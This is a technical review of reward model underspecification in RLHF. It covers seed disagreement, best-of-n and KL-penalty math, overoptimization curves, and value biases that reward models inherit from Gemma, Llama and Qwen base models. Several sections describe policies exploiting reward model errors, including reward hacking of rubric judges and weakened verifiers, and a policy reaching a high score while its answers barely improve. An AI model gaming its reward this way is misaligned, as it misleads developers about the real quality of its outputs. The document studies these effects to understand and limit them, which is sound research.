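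They attribute the disagreement to limited data and the randomness of training, but their design points mostly to unfinished training. All ten heads see the same comparisons in the same order, because one pass through the shared network produces all ten scores. Apart from the first head's earlier training, only the starting weights differ. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the weights of a linear head, and weight decay leaves essentially one lowest point, so with enough training all ten heads should arrive at nearly the same weights. But the heads trained for 2,060 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, which lets a weight move by roughly 0.02 at most. The spread would probably shrink if they trained for longer on the same comparisons. A developer who stops that early still gets scores that depend on the seed.

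### Newer and larger models

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which presents a method for choosing which comparisons to collect, trained its reward model with five seeds and tested each version on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models. The overall score varied by about 0.011, but the score on the part that depends on subtle differences between answers varied by 0.072. The average score on a benchmark can therefore be stable even when scores on one kind of comparison depend heavily on the seed.

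*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, October 2026) measures how much five preference models disagree on individual comparisons. Each model takes a prompt and two answers and gives the probability that the first answer is better. The models were trained with different seeds on separate shares of the prompts, using labels from a language model. On 37,614 held-out comparisons, the average of the five predictions matched the label 75.7 percent of the time. Accuracy was 92.0 percent on the tenth of comparisons where the models disagreed least and 59.4 percent on the tenth where they disagreed most.

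These held-out comparisons came from the same pool as the training data, and no policy had yet been optimized against the reward models. Large disagreements therefore occur even on an ordinary test set, though they don't show up in overall accuracy. The five models were also trained on different comparisons, so the seed accounts for only part of the disagreement.

None of these newer studies repeats pretraining with a new seed. *RewardUQ* covers Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but the members of each ensemble start from the same pretrained network.

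### From disagreement to an undetermined reward

*Helping or Herding?* concludes from its experiment that the preference data underspecify the reward once optimization has shifted the answers.

1. The reward models fit the preference data equally well.
2. They give different scores to the same new answers.
3. The differences change which answers win, at some cost in quality.
4. Therefore the preference data do not determine the reward.

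The second step is the most secure. Centring the scores removes prompt constants, and the table also shows that averaging over models removes what remains, since all three kinds of score start from the same 0.673 at n = 1. The last two columns of the table depend only on the order of the answers, and they also show disagreement, so the models differ in more than the scale of their scores.

Agreement between reward models is harder to interpret than disagreement, because two models can make the same prediction based on different features. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes this case from models that disagree on individual inputs. Two reward models might both rank a summary first, one because it is accurate and the other because it is long. They would then disagree on a prompt where the longest summary is inaccurate.

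### Equal accuracy and equal fit

The claim of equal fit rests on accuracy, which ignores how far apart the two scores are, although the training loss depends on it.

Suppose two reward models each get seven of ten comparisons right. Model A always scores the response it prefers 1 point higher than the other, and model B always scores its preferred response 4 points higher. Model A therefore gives its preferred response a 73 percent chance of winning, which is close to its actual success rate, and its total loss over the ten comparisons is 6.1. Model B gives its preferred response a 98 percent chance, and its three mistakes bring its total loss to 12.2. Despite the equal accuracy, the recorded choices are more than 400 times as probable under A as under B.

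*RewardUQ* therefore measures accuracy separately from calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match how often the predictions come true. In its tests, smaller models' probabilities clustered around 50 percent, while larger models tended to be overconfident.

Small differences in fit add up over a large dataset. If one of the 25 reward models had an average loss 0.01 below another's over 10,000 comparisons, the data would be e^100 times as probable under the first. The accuracies that Eisenstein and colleagues report are compatible with differences of that size. The comparisons may therefore strongly favour some of the 25 models, and accuracy may be too coarse to show it.

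The evaluator's accuracy raises a related doubt. The evaluator learned from the same Reddit comparisons and reached 79.5 percent, so models at 71.4 percent had failed to learn a good deal that could be learned from the data. They may disagree because they missed different things. Their disagreement therefore does not show that models at the best available fit would also disagree. The team trained only one evaluator per task, so its experiment doesn't measure disagreement between seeds at that level.

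These objections concern what the data determine in principle, but underspecification requires only equal test performance, not equal fit. A developer who trains at this size and selects by held-out accuracy will get one of these 25 models more or less by chance, even if a finer measure might have favoured a particular one.

### Disagreements between good answers

Two reward models that pick different summaries out of 64 may both have picked good ones. The policy may write several near-copies of its best summary, and a tiny difference in score then determines which one each model picks. The 26 percent rate of identical picks therefore exaggerates how much the models disagree in practice.

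The disagreement looks milder in the scores. The model that picked the summary scores it 2.21 above the average summary, which under the Bradley-Terry model would give it about a 90 percent chance of winning a comparison against that average summary. Models with a different pretraining seed score it 1.68 above the average, for a chance of about 84 percent. All of them score the pick far above average, but its lead is about a quarter smaller under the models with a different seed.

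We need evidence from outside the 25 models to tell whether that quarter reflects real quality. Formenti and colleagues provide some by asking their labelling model for 11 verdicts on each of 1,600 comparisons between answers from policies they had not yet optimized. In 4.4 percent of the comparisons, the five preference models disagreed strongly and their average picked the wrong answer. In 2.6 percent, both of these things happened and more than 80 percent of the verdicts favoured the same answer. So in about three out of five of these errors, one answer was clearly better and choosing the wrong one would matter. The verdicts come from a language model, though, and people might see more ties or fewer.

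In the T5 experiment, answers that several reward models chose together did better with the independent evaluator. That would be hard to explain if the models disagreed only about equally good answers.

Held-out accuracy is also a weak guide to which reward model will work best for a policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that the most accurate reward model was not necessarily the most effective in RLHF, and that different policies did best with different reward models. In best-of-n, a perfectly accurate reward model would always find the best answer because it ranks every pair correctly, but reward models at 70 percent accuracy are far from that limit.

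### Too few comparisons or the wrong kind

The last step of the argument is the weakest. Even if the reward models fit equally well and disagree in ways that matter, the only problem with the comparisons might be that there are too few of them.

Ganesh and colleagues distinguish ambiguity inherent in the data distribution, which nothing reduces, from ambiguity that arises because training approximates that distribution from a finite sample. Better data and algorithms reduce the second kind. *RewardUQ* consistently treats disagreement between reward models as ambiguity from limited data. If that is right, the spread between seeds will shrink as developers collect more comparisons of the same kind. If the comparisons never vary some feature that matters, as in the list example, the spread will level off instead.

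The T5 experiment cannot separate these cases because each task had a fixed set of comparisons. A rough calculation shows how varying the number of comparisons could help. With 3 billion parameters and different pretraining seeds, about 24 percent of the variance in the summary scores is not shared between models. If all of it comes from limited data and shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of comparisons, ten times as many comparisons would raise the correlation from 0.76 to about 0.97, and two models would pick the same one of two summaries about 92 percent of the time instead of 78. If all of it comes from features that the comparisons never vary, agreement would stay at 78 percent. Real results would presumably fall between the two, and a developer could use them to decide whether to buy more labels or different ones.

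Seed disagreement can also understate how uncertain the reward is. In the earlier example, only ten of the 10,000 training pairs differ by a list item. If a developer fits the reward per item with a simple model whose loss has one lowest point, every seed gives the same estimate because every run sees the same ten pairs, but the estimate is still imprecise. Retraining on the same data shows how much the result depends on the starting point, but misses the uncertainty that comes from which comparisons happened to be collected. Formenti and colleagues trained their preference models on separate shares of the data, so differences between those models reflect both. Neither agreement nor disagreement between seeds therefore proves whether the data determine the reward.

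The five T5 networks of each size learned from different text because pretraining ended before a full pass over the corpus. Training on identical preference data did not override the differences left by pretraining. Those differences may come from the text as well as from arbitrary initial weights, and longer pretraining on more of the same corpus might reduce them. But different text cannot be the whole explanation, because reward models with the same pretraining seed had learned from the same text and started from the same weights, and with 3 billion parameters they still picked different summaries out of 64 in 57 percent of cases.

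## How optimization turns disagreement into different behaviour

Optimization favours the answers with the highest scores, and an answer can score very high partly because the reward model overrates it. Equally accurate reward models overrate different answers, so optimizing against each leads to different behaviour. In best-of-n sampling, the effect follows from simple statistics and stays modest. Reinforcement learning can make it much larger, because answers that the starting policy almost never produced can become common.

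### Selecting on the score also selects on the error

Write an answer's score as its quality plus the reward model's error:

score = quality + error.

Suppose that, across the policy's answers to one prompt, quality and error are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score, their sum, then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 64 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.34, so the highest score among 64 answers averages about 3.3. Quality and error each contribute half of that, about 1.66, because they vary equally. Errors average zero across all answers, but selecting the highest score favours answers with positive errors.

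Selection still helps, since the winner's quality is 1.66 above average, but a scorer without error would have found an answer with a quality of 2.34.

When quality and error have different variances, the share of the gain that is real quality equals the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances. If quality has a variance of 1 and error has a variance of 0.25, that share is 80 percent. Gao and colleagues point out that with this kind of error, quality must keep rising with the score, however strong the selection. The score overstates the gain, but the error cannot explain why quality would fall.

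Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, limit the overstatement without assuming anything about how quality is distributed. Suppose that the errors average zero over the candidate answers and that their tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve with variance v. If a reward model picks the best of K candidates, the expected gap between the winner's score and its quality is at most

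√(2 v log K).

The winner's error is at most the largest error among the candidates, so it is enough to bound the largest error. For any t > 0, its expected value is at most log K / t + t·v/2. Choosing t = √(2 log K / v) minimizes this bound and gives the formula, √(2v log K). Any prompt constant in the score is added to it.

With v = 1 and K = 64 the bound is 2.88, well above the 1.66 in the example, because it also covers less favourable cases. If all 64 answers are equally good, for instance, selection depends only on error, and the winner's expected error is 2.34. The bound grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of K, reaching only 4.08 at 4,096 candidates. Afrin and Shihab also show that the winner's quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice the bound. In the example, this allows a loss of up to 5.8, while the actual loss is about 0.7, so the result is more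 useful as a guarantee than as a prediction.

The bound also holds for a search where later candidates depend on earlier scores, provided that each new candidate's errors average zero given everything before it. Reinforcement learning is likely to break this condition. Each update makes overrated answers more probable, so the errors of the policy's next answers tend to average more than zero.

### A growing gap and a constant share

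Much the same calculation shows why the share of a pick's gain that a second reward model confirms hardly changes with n. Let s1 and s2 be the two models' scores for answers to one prompt, and ρ their correlation. Under a joint bell curve with equal variances,

average s2, given s1 = (mean of s2) + ρ · (s1 − mean of s1).

Best-of-n chooses an answer using only the first model's score, s1. The chosen answer's expected lead over the average answer is therefore ρ times as large under the second model as under the first, for any n. The gap between the two leads is (1 − ρ) times the lead under the first model, so it grows with n.

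The published tables of Eisenstein and colleagues allow a check at every n they tried. These figures are for Reddit summaries and reward models with 3 billion parameters. Each gain is the chosen summary's score minus the average summary's score.

| n | Gain under the picking model | Gain under models with a different pretraining seed | Share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.636 | 0.486 | 76.4% | 0.150 |
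| 4 | 1.107 | 0.840 | 75.9% | 0.267 |
| 8 | 1.484 | 1.133 | 76.3% | 0.351 |
| 16 | 1.776 | 1.350 | 76.0% | 0.426 |
| 32 | 2.013 | 1.530 | 76.0% | 0.483 |
| 64 | 2.208 | 1.676 | 75.9% | 0.532 |

The share holds at every n because, in this experiment, the second model's average score rose in a nearly straight line with the first model's. This doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve, and they don't quite follow one. The gain at n = 64 is 3.5 times the gain at n = 2, while a bell curve would give about 4.2 times.

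The prediction is slightly less accurate for smaller reward models. From n = 2 to n = 64, the share falls from 83 to 80 percent with 220 million parameters and from 76 to 74 percent with 770 million. These models may agree slightly less about the highest-scoring answers, but best-of-64 doesn't reach answers on which they largely stop agreeing.

An error that both reward models make raises both scores and counts as agreement, so the 76 percent does not estimate how much of the gain is real quality.

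### What the KL penalty does to an error

Best-of-n can return an answer only if the policy generates it at least once in n attempts, so the answer's probability can rise by at most a factor of n. With best-of-64, a one-in-a-million answer has at most a 64-in-a-million chance of being returned. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does not cap the increase in an answer's probability this way.

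For one prompt, the best possible policy under that penalty is the one already given,

π*(y) = π_sft(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z.

To see why it is the best, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = λ log(π*(y)/π_sft(y)) + λ log Z. If we substitute this for r(y) in the penalized objective, the terms in π_sft cancel and leave

λ log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy can do better.

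For two answers a and b, the odds of a over b under π* are the original odds times exp((r(a) − r(b))/λ). If the reward model overrates a by 0.5, this error multiplies the odds by e (about 2.7) when λ = 0.5, and by e⁵ (about 148) when λ = 0.1. An error of 0.5 is about as large as the gap in the last row of the table. Eisenstein and colleagues used values of λ between 0.01 and 0.5.

Suppose a and b are equally good and equally probable before optimization. One reward model overrates a by 0.5, and another, trained with a different seed, overrates b by 0.5. Each would match about half of people's choices between the two, so held-out accuracy cannot distinguish the models. With λ = 0.5, when the policy optimized against the first model writes either a or b, it writes a 73 percent of the time. For the policy optimized against the second model, the figure is 27 percent. With λ = 0.1, the figures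 are 99.3 and 0.7 percent.

A low λ magnifies real differences in quality in the same way, so the harm depends on how errors and quality combine. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an exact expression. Let r* be the true quality, N the error (the score minus r*), and w = exp(r*/λ) / E[exp(r*/λ)] the factor by which the ideal policy, optimized against r* itself, changes an answer's probability. The quality lost by optimizing against the reward model instead is

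Cov( r*, w · (1 − exp(N/λ) / E*[exp(N/λ)]) ).

Cov and E are the covariance and average over the starting policy's answers, and E* is the average over the ideal policy's answers. The loss is large when the errors are highest on poor answers.

Suppose answer A has quality 1, answer B has quality 0, and the starting policy is equally likely to write either. If the reward model overrates B by 1.5, B outscores A. With λ = 0.5, a policy optimized for true quality would write A 88 percent of the time, while one optimized for the reward model writes it 27 percent of the time, a loss of 0.61 in expected quality. With λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. But if the reward model overrates B by only 0.5, A still scores higher, and lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the loss from 0.15 to 0.007.

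Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the impact of a reward model's errors grows exponentially as λ falls. In this example, only the error that reverses the ranking has this effect. But a language allows so many possible answers that such errors are probably easy to find. At λ = 0.1, an extra score of about 2 makes up for an original probability one billion times lower.

Training does not reach π*. On a task that rewards safe answers, Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated that the largest possible gain in score was 2.76 within the range of KL divergence they studied. Best-of-n reached 2.72, while the best runs of PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, reached 2.08 and 2.12. The formula therefore shows which way training pushes a policy, but the trained policy's distribution can be quite different from π*.

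### Leaving the region where reward models agree

The analysis so far holds the reward model's errors fixed, but its typical error may grow during optimization because the policy starts to write answers unlike those in the preference data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the resulting error in the average score using the reward model's squared error on its own training distribution and a coefficient that measures how far the policy's answers have moved from that distribution.

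Suppose one kind of answer makes up 1 percent of the answers in the preference data and half of what the optimized policy writes, while all other answers keep the same proportions to one another. The coefficient in the standard inequality behind such bounds is then about 25, and the inequality multiplies the typical error by the square root of that, about 5. A reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.2 on its training distribution could therefore misjudge the policy's average quality by as much as about 1.0. The bound gives no guarantee if the policy writes answers that could not have occurred in the training distribution.

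*RewardBench 2* found a matching pattern in practice. Reward models trained on answers from other policies, or on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, did well on the benchmark and in best-of-n but lagged behind in PPO. Best-of-n chooses among answers that the starting policy already writes, so a reward model can work well there and still give poor guidance on answers further from that policy's own.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much reward models agreed as a policy learned to summarize Reddit posts. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five answers per prompt from the policy and computed the Spearman rank correlation for each pair of reward models. The correlation is 1 if both models put the five answers in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. It fell as training went on, and it fell further when λ was low. It was substantially lower for models with different pretraining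 seeds than for those that shared one.

This supports the idea that reinforcement learning moves the policy out of the region where the reward models agree, but the correlation could also fall for another reason. As a policy concentrates on high-scoring answers, its five samples become more alike and differ less in quality. If the variance that two reward models share drops from 3 to 1 while each model's own error variance stays at 1, their correlation drops from 0.75 to 0.5, even though neither model's errors have grown. The rank correlations can't separate this effect from larger errors.

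The evaluator's scores show whether the answers got worse. In the dialogue task, Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies to near convergence at several values of λ. With individual reward models of 220 million parameters, the evaluator's average score fell from 1.43 at λ = 0.1 to 1.03 at λ = 0.05 and −0.35 at λ = 0.025, so loosening the penalty made the answers much worse. With 3 billion parameters, the score rose from 1.59 to 2.02 and 2.32 over the same three settings and fell slightly, to 2.25, only at λ = 0.01.

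These figures probably overstate the policies' quality, because the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues also compared answers using PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on those data. It chose answers from the policies with the highest KL divergence less often than answers from policies with more moderate divergence.

Policies optimized against different reward models also came to write differently. Eisenstein and colleagues counted how many dialogue answers were lists, using five reward models with 770 million parameters each and different pretraining seeds. About 8 percent of the answers in the preference data were lists. By the end of training, the share had risen to roughly half under three of the reward models but not under the other two. This closely resembles the earlier example, in which the comparisons did not determine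 the reward for a list item.

### Overoptimization curves since 2022

Gao and colleagues published the first careful curves of overoptimization in October 2022, a year before the T5 experiment. Human judgments were too expensive to collect at every stage of optimization, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of the pairs, optimized policies against these models, and scored the results with the gold model.

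The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fit the gain:

best-of-n: d · (α − β·d)
reinforcement learning: d · (α − β·log d).

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. For best-of-n, the curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is back to zero at twice that distance. The team chose the formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their curves peaked later and higher. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a given score, though its peak was higher.

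Independent error of the kind in the first example would lower α but could not make the curve turn down. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn to features that correlate with quality in the training data but not outside it. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep raising the score for length past the point where length helps. Fresh comparisons from the current policy should reduce this effect. Under their formula, if a developer collects new comparisons and retrains the reward model halfway, the final gain increases by β·d·log 2. For a run that would otherwise stop at its peak, that is a 69 percent improvement, provided that α and β stay the same after retraining.

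"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found weak evidence for its hypothesis that two reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons hold up equally well under optimization, whatever their size and the number of comparisons they were trained on. However, most of the points in that analysis were averages over several seeds. Loss may predict how well a typical reward model of a given kind will hold up, while the seed may still determine which errors the policy exploits.

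*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reported that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Overoptimization therefore occurs in these methods too. The evidence for the formula itself is weaker, because a quadratic curve in d fits about equally well.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found that whether a KL penalty can fail completely depends on how often extreme errors occur. Suppose that a policy moves a small probability ε onto answers with a score of 100, which raises the average score by 100ε. If scores follow a standard bell curve, such answers are so rare that the move adds roughly 5,000ε to the KL divergence. If the chance of a score above S falls off only as 1/S³, it adds about 14ε. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is about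 500ε in the first case, which outweighs the gain, but only about 1.4ε in the second. In the second case, the policy can reach a very high average score while hardly any of its answers improve. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked more like the first case, but they warn that future sources of reward may not.

For best-of-n, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which selecting harder against an imperfect reward must eventually lower true quality, and gives a procedure for finding the right amount of selection. The 2022 work had no simple rule for the effect of the number of comparisons, M. When Aouad and colleagues varied M from 600 to 300,000 and tuned n for each reward model, the height of the peak grew linearly with √(log M), in keeping with their ceiling. Buying more comparisons of the same kind is therefore an expensive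 way to raise the peak.

Newer experiments track the gap between reward and truth while a policy trains, often with rewards that don't come from human preferences at all:

- *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies with 7 to 32 billion parameters on scores that a language model gave by checking a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger models then judged the same answers by the same criteria, and policies still exploited the weaker judge at the larger sizes.
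- *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a policy with 4 billion parameters on deliberately weakened automatic checkers while an exact one scored every answer. Compared with training on the exact reward, one of the weakened checkers cost true reward in every replication, though not always by a statistically significant margin.
- *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) found no such gap. Its reward comes from a judge whose probabilities the experimenters had adjusted, before training, to match how often answers were correct. Over 100 steps and 25,600 answers from a policy with 1.7 billion parameters, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy.

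This run lasted only a hundred steps, compared with the 20,000 that Eisenstein and colleagues used, and a policy has less room to exploit the reward on questions with an answer key than in open-ended writing. The result still shows that a policy can change its answers while the reward continues to track their quality. The judge had been adjusted on answers from four other language models and was not given the policy's own answers until training began, so in this case its errors did not grow as the policy moved away from the data.

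## What pretraining contributes to a reward model's scores

Fine-tuning on preference data changes only part of what a network learned in pretraining. When the preference data doesn't determine an answer's score, the score depends largely on the checkpoint, the saved weights from which fine-tuning began. Reward models that start from the same checkpoint therefore tend to give unfamiliar answers similar scores, while those built on different families of language model, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, score them differently. Some of these differences are visible before anyone collects preference data.

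### Why a shared checkpoint produces similar scores

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) analyses a small model with the same two parts as a reward model. A matrix B, which comes from pretraining, turns the features x of an input into an internal representation Bx, and a head v turns that representation into a number:

score = v · Bx.

The paper proves its result for ordinary labelled examples, but the same algebra applies to comparisons. The loss on a pair depends only on d, the difference between the features of the two answers, and each training step changes B by a multiple of v dᵀ. If the two answers never differ on a feature u, then d · u = 0 for every pair. The change in Bu is a multiple of v (d · u), which is zero, so fine-tuning leaves the pretrained representation of that feature unchanged.

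The head does change, so the feature's score can change too. Suppose again that the two responses in each training pair have the same number of list items. One pretrained network may represent a list item as half a unit of clear organization, a quality that people like and that varies within the training pairs. If the head learns to give one point per unit of organization, each list item adds 0.5 points. A network from a different pretraining run may represent a list item as half a unit of padding. If the head learns to subtract one point per unit of padding, each list item lowers the score by 0.5 points. These two values of w, 0.5 and −0.5, are the ones that reversed the ranking in the earlier list example.

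A new fine-tuning seed doesn't change how the first network represents a list item, and the comparisons determine the score for organization fairly closely, so every reward model built on that network should end up near 0.5. These models will still vary somewhat because the head starts from random weights and the comparisons don't determine all of those weights. The result holds only roughly for real networks, which have many nonlinear layers.

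An experiment in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* supports the same conclusion. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained a "teacher" language model to prefer a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" on the filtered sequences and checked whether it had picked up the preference. With Pythia, a small open model, 97 percent of students that started from the teacher's checkpoint gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When student and teacher shared their initial weights but had seen the pretraining text in a different order, the figures were 47 percent and 6 points. When they shared neither, the figures were 19 percent and 0.8 points. The effect of training on numbers on answers about animals therefore depended mostly on whether student and teacher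 shared a checkpoint. In OLMo, another open model family, a shared checkpoint again had by far the largest effect, but shared initial weights alone made no difference.

The pretrained checkpoint matters most on unfamiliar inputs. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared copies of BERT and found that, on ordinary test examples, pairs with different pretraining seeds agreed only 1 to 2 percent less often than pairs with the same seed. The difference was much larger on test sets that departed from the training data. Reward models show a similar pattern. In the T5 experiment, reward models with the same pretraining seed agreed on the best of 64 summaries more often than those with different seeds.

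Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, looked for the cause inside the network. They pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their initial weights and the order of their training data. They fine-tuned each model to compute the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. Each fine-tuning question used four cities from the Americas or four from the rest of the world, and the test questions mixed the two groups.

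All 278 networks finished pretraining with losses within 5 percent of one another. After fine-tuning, the median accuracy on unmixed questions was 0.89, but accuracy on mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Pretraining loss poorly predicted generalization, as only two of the 27 networks with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalized best. Yang and Park also tried fourteen fine-tuning seeds on each of seven networks. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except in borderline networks.

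They then trained two poor networks to reproduce the internal representation of a good one, which raised their accuracy on mixed questions to about 0.28. Training them to match the good network's outputs instead left their accuracy at 0.07. This is good evidence that the representation caused the difference, but the task was artificial and used no preference data.

### Scoring every one-word answer

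In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied what real reward models inherit from their base models. Their method, exhaustive token search, gives a reward model a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and has it score every token in its vocabulary as the complete answer. A token is a word or a fragment of one. The Llama 3 vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma's about 256,000, so the search takes a lot of compute but is feasible. It is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring one-token answer, and the choice of answers to score doesn't depend on a policy.

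*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love", and the one built on Llama to variants of "freedom". Across ten reward models, the base model alone accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how similarly they ranked the whole vocabulary. But most of that effect disappeared once the analysis also included each model's position on the RewardBench leaderboard. The coefficients were then 0.05 for a shared base model and 0.69 for a similar position. Reward models of similar quality ranked tokens similarly, and sharing a base model added little when the comparison covered the whole vocabulary, including code fragments and punctuation.

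Christian and colleagues therefore looked only at words that express values. They used a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into agency (individual goals, as in "freedom", "success" and "ability") and communion (relationships, as in "love", "family" and "friendship"). They tested ten leading open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. The 54 prompts varied the original question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. For each model and prompt, they took the median rank of the words in each category. Ranks are a sensible choice because they don't depend on prompt constants or the scale of a model's scores.

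When the prompt asked for the best thing, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than reward models built on Gemma did. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, so it is unlikely that each group simply gives certain words high scores whatever the question.

The effect size, Cohen's d, was between 0.40 and 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. For two bell curves, a value of 0.4 means that a random member of the higher group scores above a random member of the lower one about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. The contrast was clearer among the ten highest-scoring tokens, which included on average five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma group, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the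 Llama group. Both groups had more communion than agency words there, so the families differ in degree.

A second dictionary, of moral vocabulary, gave less consistent results. When prompts asked for the best thing, Llama reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma reward models did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. Only the difference for care reversed cleanly when prompts asked for the worst thing. The evidence is therefore strong for agency and communion but much weaker for other values.

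One-word answers are also unlike the text that reward models usually score. This makes them good for exposing scores that preference data leave open, but scoring "freedom" above "love" may not affect how a model ranks two paragraphs about tax law. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* searched for high-scoring answers of two and nine tokens and found the same broad patterns, though an automatic search of this kind does not produce ordinary prose. A word that is one token for Gemma may be several for Llama, so a comparison across whole vocabularies can use only the tokens they share. Christian and colleagues did not train a policy against any of the ten models.

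### The same difference in the base models

If a reward model's bias comes from pretraining, the language model it was built from should already show that bias. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 nouns as answers to the same prompts. Llama ranked the agency nouns higher and Gemma the communion nouns, and again the pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The pattern appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions, so it came before any training on human preferences.

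They also searched the shared vocabulary for the largest differences between the families, using the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. If a policy π₂ is the result of optimizing π₁ against a reward r, then

r(x, y) = λ · log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)) + a constant for the prompt.

Any two language models define a reward that would turn the first into the second, which is the logarithm of the second model's probability divided by the first's. In practice this log ratio is largest for junk tokens that neither model would write, so the score is the log ratio multiplied by the average of the two probabilities. A token with a probability of 0.05 in the first model and 0.5 in the second gets a score of 0.63. A token with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a million has a log ratio six times as large but a score close to zero.

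For the prompt about the greatest thing, "Freedom" scored highest of all tokens in the direction from Gemma 2B to Llama 3B, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model of up to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size. This difference between Gemma and Llama is therefore not limited to small models, at least in the base models' probabilities.

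Higher scores for common words are another trace of pretraining. In the earlier study, eight of the ten reward models gave higher scores to more common words on the "greatest thing" prompt. Five still did so after the analysis controlled for common words being more positive on average.

### How much preference data removes the difference

Published reward models differ in training data and methods as well as base model. To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with the same comparisons, settings and Bradley-Terry loss. Each run made two passes over the data in batches of 16 comparisons. They saved the model every 1,000 steps and ran the token search on each saved version.

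The Gemma and Llama reward models were trained for two passes over about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset. The gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four saved versions, and then barely changed through the end of the second pass. The Gemma model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors", while the Llama model raised its scores for "families" and lowered them for "accuracy". The ranks settled about a third of the way through training, after about 50,000 comparisons.

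They also varied the amount of data, using subsets of the Unified Feedback collection, and added a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B.

| Base models | Comparisons | Gap in agency and communion after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 13,000 to 53,000 | Remains |
| Gemma and Llama | 77,000 | Narrower, but remains |
| Gemma and Llama | 106,000 | Roughly gone |
| Qwen and Llama | 106,000 | Remains |
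| Gemma and Llama, trained by another team with a different method | over 630,000 | Remains, and is large |

The Qwen reward model leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma one, and its gap didn't narrow during training on Skywork. The last row comes from a published pair of reward models whose developers added a penalty to preserve the base model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues suggest that this method may also preserve the base model's leanings, but they did not test its effect separately.

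A simple model helps in interpreting these results. Treat the base model's score difference between two kinds of answer as an initial guess that carries as much weight as m comparisons, and let M be the number of training comparisons that contain information about that difference. The trained reward model then averages the two, and the share of the initial guess that survives is

m / (m + M).

If m is 20,000 and every comparison is informative, 61 percent of the guess remains after 13,000 comparisons, 16 percent after 106,000 and 3 percent after 632,000. If no comparison is informative, M is zero and the guess does not change, however large the dataset.

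More comparisons of the same general kind shrank the gap between Gemma and Llama, so it behaves like a weakly determined difference. The scores of "love" and "freedom" must therefore have depended on something that the comparisons varied. Qwen's gap could also be weakly determined, with a stronger initial guess, or it could involve a difference that the comparisons hardly cover. A run with several hundred thousand comparisons might show which. A penalty that preserves the base model raises m, which would explain why the published pair kept its gap after six times as much data. So the number of comparisons a developer needs depends on the base model and the training method, and 100,000 is not a general threshold.

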